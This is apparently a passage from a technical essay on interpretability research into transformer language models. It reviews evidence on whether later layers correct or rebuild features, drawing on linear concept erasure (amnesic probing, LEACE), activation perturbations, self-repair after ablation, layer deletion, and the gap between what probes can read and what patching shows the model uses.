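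The shared activation makes consolidation harder to study. Suppose the wheel feature has a value of 0.6 at layer 5 for an image with a wheel and 0.4 for an image without one, and a later layer corrects these values to 1.0 and 0. A crosscoder feature can scale its value between the two layers, but only by the same factor for every image, and no single factor turns 0.6 into 1.0 and 0.4 into 0. The crosscoder must leave an error or use a second feature for the correction. If one crosscoder feature accurately reconstructs a direction at many layers, the direction's values at those layers are roughly proportional, which is evidence against consolidation over those layers.

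Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design, in which the autoencoder received all the layers' vectors joined into one, and abandoned it for a related reason. It gave only one set of activations for all layers, so they could not plot how a feature's activation changed with depth. They also doubted that one set of features should describe both an early layer, which mostly represents the token itself, and a later layer, which represents its context.

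*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing the residual stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, with a separate direction for each. This suits a feature that several MLPs strengthen in turn. The contributions all depend on the feature's value at the layer where it was read, so later ones can rescale that value but can't correct an error in it.

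A correction based on new evidence would therefore need another transcoder feature that reads the residual stream at a later layer and writes along or against the original feature's direction. An experimenter could search for such pairs and check whether the later feature is active mainly on inputs where the earlier one was wrong. A later feature that only amplifies the earlier one would be active whenever the earlier one was, whether or not the earlier one was right.

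## Removing a feature midway and watching what later layers do

If a probe for a feature scores 90% at every layer from 10 to 30, the residual stream may hold one copy that no layer changes, or each layer may be rebuilding the feature from other information. Removing the feature at layer 10 can distinguish these cases, because it becomes readable again only if later layers rebuild it.

### Erasing part of speech

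Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT. They trained a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict a property, then applied a projection P that removes every direction the classifier uses, so that W·P·h = 0 for any activation vector h. A new classifier could often still predict the property from other directions, so they removed those too. They stopped when the best classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label.

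One experiment tested for recovery by erasing part of speech (12 tags) at one layer, letting the remaining layers run as usual and training new probes on them. After erasure at any of the first seven layers, the later probes scored 5.7 to 12.7 points below their normal accuracy. The drop was 16.6 to 46.4 points after erasure in the second half of the network.

Part of speech does come back, which version A (one exact write) doesn't predict. But the word alone often determines its part of speech. "Happiest" is an adjective wherever it occurs, so a later layer that can still identify the word can work out the tag again, much as an early layer did. Late erasures leave fewer layers to do this, which may be why they did more lasting damage.

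The results for masked words partly support the idea that later layers work out the tag from the word. BERT doesn't see a masked word and has to infer it from context. After erasure at the second layer, probes on the later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag. Without the word, BERT recovered very little of the tag information. But it recovered more after erasures in the upper layers, which is the opposite of the pattern for visible words. Elazar and colleagues don't explain why.

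#### What a linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when an erasure works. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. The method makes the smallest edit that achieves this:

x − W⁺·P·W·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, this method removes 17 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues used a method that removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, after which a classifier could still do slightly better than guessing.

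A feature can leave a trace even when the average activation is the same with and without it. Suppose the stream's value h along some direction is +1 or −1 with equal probability when the feature is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both classes average 0, so a linear probe fails and LEACE changes nothing. But two neurons in the next layer can compute the absolute value of h, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear probe after that layer reads the feature perfectly. This looks as if the network recovered the feature from independent evidence, but the layer only made a trace that the erasure missed linearly readable.

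Information can also return from other positions. Erasing the part of speech of "bank" at its own position leaves intact the evidence from the neighbouring "the", which an attention head can bring back. Elazar and colleagues also didn't edit BERT's special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of the text. Version C requires this kind of evidence from other positions, because a later layer could use it to correct the feature.

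An experimenter could check for non-linear traces by training a small non-linear probe right after the erasure. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) instead fitted linear probes to the last encoder layer, after erasing syntactic properties throughout the encoders of small translation and parsing models. The highest accuracy was 9.7%, and the paper concludes that non-linear traces were negligible. The low accuracy is reasonable evidence that the encoder didn't turn non-linear traces back into linear ones, but only if the last erasure came before the layer that the probe read. A linear probe fitted directly after a linear erasure has to fail, even if non-linear traces remain.

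#### One layer or all of them

How much erasing a feature harms prediction depends on the layer and the erasure method. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer of BERT at a time, with the words visible, and found the most damage at layer 11 of 12. Erasing it there lowered word prediction by 41 points more than removing an equal number of random directions did. *LEACE* also found the largest drop at layer 11, with only mild effects up to layer 8. In the same experiments, however, the older method did the most damage at layer 6, probably because it removes hundreds of dimensions that also carry other information.

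If later layers can restore a feature, one has to erase it repeatedly to find out how much the model depends on it. *LEACE* does this with concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues to the top. Erasers fitted in advance on the unedited model might miss information, because each edit changes what the later layers compute. The table shows how well language models predicted text after scrubbing, in bits per byte (lower is better).

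| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Without linearly readable part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequency. Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the number of lost dimensions doesn't explain the result. Another erasure method, which makes larger edits than LEACE, did more damage in every model. This suggests that some of the loss under LEACE could also come from removing other information that correlates with part of speech.

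Erasing a feature at one early layer of BERT has a mild effect, while erasing features at every layer of LLaMA and Pythia has a severe one. This fits the idea that later layers normally compensate for a single erasure. A direct test would use both kinds of erasure on the same model and record how much each new eraser has to remove, since that is the amount of linear information the preceding layer has put back.

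### Small changes and the response to them

Erasure is a drastic edit. A gentler experiment moves the activations a little and checks whether the later layers undo the change, as the theory of error correction predicts. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts, recorded the stream at the last token of each after the first layer, and called the two vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by

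A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activations moved. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts that ended in near-synonyms, it changed at a steady rate.

Untrained models showed no such plateaus. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

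A plateau could also arise because no later layer uses the direction of the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test for this. If later layers correct interference while preserving features, they should respond sooner to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change split between two features. The researchers estimated feature directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They turned the stream at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another, or towards a mixture, and recorded how far they could go before the activations near the output changed substantially. Let t1 and t2 be these distances for the two directions alone. A mixture that reaches its limit at s1 along one direction and s2 along the other then satisfies

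(s1/t1)^p + (s2/t2)^p = 1

If p is 2, the model's response depends only on the overall size of the change, after adjusting for its sensitivity to each direction. If p is greater than 2, a change that mixes two directions must be larger than a change along one of them to produce the same response, after the same adjustment. The median p across pairs of estimated feature directions was 2.30 in Gemma 2 9B, and p was also above 2 in five models from other families. For random directions and other controls, p was close to 2.

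The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone. That is 4.6% further for p = 2.3, compared with 41% if each feature had a completely independent threshold. The true effect may be larger, because the estimated directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus may have another cause, such as a general tendency to return activations to their usual range. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features.

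Separate evidence for that general tendency comes from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026). Finlayson and colleagues generated random vectors with the same averages and covariances as a model's real activations and inserted them into the stream. Real activations usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer, but the random ones shrank at many layers. After more layers, the random ones grew much as real activations do, which the researchers interpret as gradual error correction.

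Later layers can move an activation back to its usual range without making a feature more accurate. A random vector has no correct part of speech to recover. If a real activation encodes a noun as a verb, a layer that pushes it towards the nearest typical activation will make it look more clearly like a verb. Finlayson and colleagues found the same growth pattern around real activations when they removed all the preceding text except a start-of-text token. Attention then had almost no other evidence to bring in, so the pattern doesn't depend on new information about the input. Plateaus are therefore evidence for clean-up, which can help a later layer compute with a feature, but not for consolidation. One could test for consolidation by applying the same small changes to activations where a probe for a known property is wrong, and checking whether later layers move them towards the correct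 label or away from it.

### Repair after a component is removed

When experimenters remove an attention head or a whole layer's output, other components often compensate. This self-repair is easy to confuse with consolidation, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) offers a simple model that helps to distinguish them. Let u be the input, let one component write x = u, and let a later component respond with f, so that the output is

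y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose an earlier component outputs x, which is normally u, a later component outputs f, and y = x + f. If setting x to 0 doesn't change y, there are two possible explanations. The later component may always cancel the earlier one (f = −x), so y is 0 with or without the edit. Or it may self-repair, outputting 0 when x = u and u when x is missing, so y is u in both cases.

In the self-repair case, the later component has the information needed to restore the feature but adds nothing unless the feature is gone. A consolidating component would have to contribute when the feature is present but inaccurate. Recovery after removal therefore shows at most that a later layer could improve the feature. Testing whether it normally does so requires comparing what the layer writes in the unedited model with the errors already in the residual stream.

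*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how common such compensation is. It replaced the output of individual attention heads in Pythia-1B with their output on other text, and compared the resulting change in a token's final score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly adds 2 points and the score falls by only 1.5 when its output is replaced, other components have made up 0.5. Across a million tokens, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most, but the score still changed noticeably.

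Some of this compensation involves no new evidence. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where three heads in layer 9 copy the right name to the output. Two later heads normally lower the scores of names that the model is already predicting. After the experimenters removed the three copying heads, these two heads had less to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair to them. Weaker suppression raises the score for "Mary" without the model working out the name a second time. Other heads used a different mechanism, so the remaining repair may include a second source of evidence for the name.

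The cancelling between successive layers that Patrawala and colleagues discovered also responds to edits. When they scaled one layer's contribution anywhere from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's cancelling grew roughly in proportion. Unlike self-repair, this cancelling also happens when nothing has been edited. It was strongest at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and there was about one more strong cancellation per token for each additional 1,000 tokens of preceding text. If the cancelling layers use evidence from earlier text, they could be correcting features in the way version C requires. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test whether any labelled property is represented more accurately as a result.

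### Deleting and reordering whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions without retraining. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the output of every model, and the final layers were more sensitive than the middle ones. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

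Greff and colleagues attributed a similar tolerance in residual image networks to gradual refinement, and Lad and colleagues propose that the middle layers build features iteratively. But two layers that compute unrelated features in parallel could also swap places harmlessly. Many layers may also matter for only a few tokens, in which case deleting one would leave most predictions intact.

A next-token prediction also combines everything the model has computed. A deleted layer may have improved a low-level feature, created a high-level one or adjusted the scores of a few words, and we can't tell which from the share of unchanged predictions. Probing for a known feature after the deletion is more informative. Suppose four layers each contribute an independent readout with a separation d' of 2. Together they have a d' of 4 and an accuracy of 98%. Deleting any one of them lowers d' to 3.46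 and accuracy to about 96%. If instead a single layer writes the feature and no other layer can replace it, deleting that layer reduces accuracy to 50% and deleting any of the others changes nothing. Self-repair would make the two cases look more alike, but the difference is large enough that it should often remain visible.

#### What the second half contributes

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examined how layers in Llama 3.1 70B depend on one another, mostly using ten school mathematics problems. The size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream drops sharply around the middle of the network, apart from a rise in the last few layers. The additions point partly against the existing stream for most of the first half, which suggests deletion, and partly along it in the second half.

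Additions that point along the stream don't necessarily show refinement, because a layer that amplified the whole stream would produce the same result without making any feature more accurate. Skipping layers gives better evidence of what the second half of the network does. When the researchers skipped a layer in that half, later layers changed their outputs relatively little, and predictions at later tokens hardly changed. But the second-half layers mattered about as much as the first-half layers for the prediction at the current token. The paper concludes that the second-half layers make largely independent adjustments to the prediction of the next word.

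The researchers found that the depth of the important layers didn't depend on the difficulty of a mathematics problem or on the number of facts a question required the model to combine. If harder problems needed more steps of composition, a model should use deeper layers for them. They also replaced one token's stream at a time with an average, uninformative vector. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and those from later steps of the calculation stayed important no longer than the rest. The result was less clear for a question that combined two facts. When the researchers fitted linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model took smaller steps through the same computation.

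Smaller steps could mean that several layers refine each feature, or that each layer computes fewer new ones. For low-level features, the more useful finding is that other tokens seem to stop depending on a token's stream around the middle of the network. If a noun's grammatical number matters mainly for a later verb, training would do little to improve how the second half of the network represents number at the noun's position. This may be one reason many probe curves for language models level off near the middle.

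### Readable is not the same as used

A probe may read a feature at a layer where the model doesn't use it. Elazar and colleagues erased several properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the visible word correctly. Before any erasure, it was right about 94% of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Guessing | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing random directions | Word prediction after erasing the property |
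|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probe for the start of a phrase did 26 points better than guessing, yet erasing this property didn't harm BERT's predictions. The probe for names did only 7 points better than guessing, but erasing names lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have needed phrase boundaries, and the information may just be left over by the last layer.

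The layer where a property is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where it matters most. When a word is visible, linear probes read its part of speech best well before layer 11, but erasing part of speech does the most damage at layer 11. When the word is masked, erasing part of speech has large effects around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Lad and colleagues also found that probes for a word's meaning in context were most accurate in the middle layers, where applying the model's output matrix still gave very uncertain predictions of the next word.

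In 2026 a researcher compared probing with patching on multiplication problems such as "7x24=168". For each layer, the researcher averaged the residual stream over many problems whose answers shared a digit or were identical, then patched these averages into a different problem at the equals sign and the first digits of the answer. When the patch was applied at layer 20, the model almost never gave the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose between layers 22 and 24 and then levelled off. A linear probe, by contrast, was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20. The researcher thought it very unlikely that the model had computed the product by layer 5, and suspected that attention had already spread enough information about the problem for a probe to use.

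A probe can get surprisingly far with such information. Suppose that attention has copied both factors, a and b, to the equals sign and that each possible value has its own direction. A linear readout can assign the weight log a to the direction for a and log b to the direction for b. Its output is

log a + log b = log(a·b)

so it ranks every product correctly by size, although no layer has multiplied anything. The model's later layers may need the answer in another format, such as separate directions for each digit. A probe's score can therefore stay flat while the network does the computation that matters.

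The patching experiment left the factors unchanged at their original positions, so layers after 20 could still read them and write the true answer over the patched one. The low success rate at layer 20 could mean that the model hadn't computed the answer yet, or that it had and later layers computed it again. Patching the positions of the factors as well would help distinguish these possibilities. If patching at layer 20 then produced the new answer only when the equals sign was patched too, the model must already have been using what it had stored at the equals sign.
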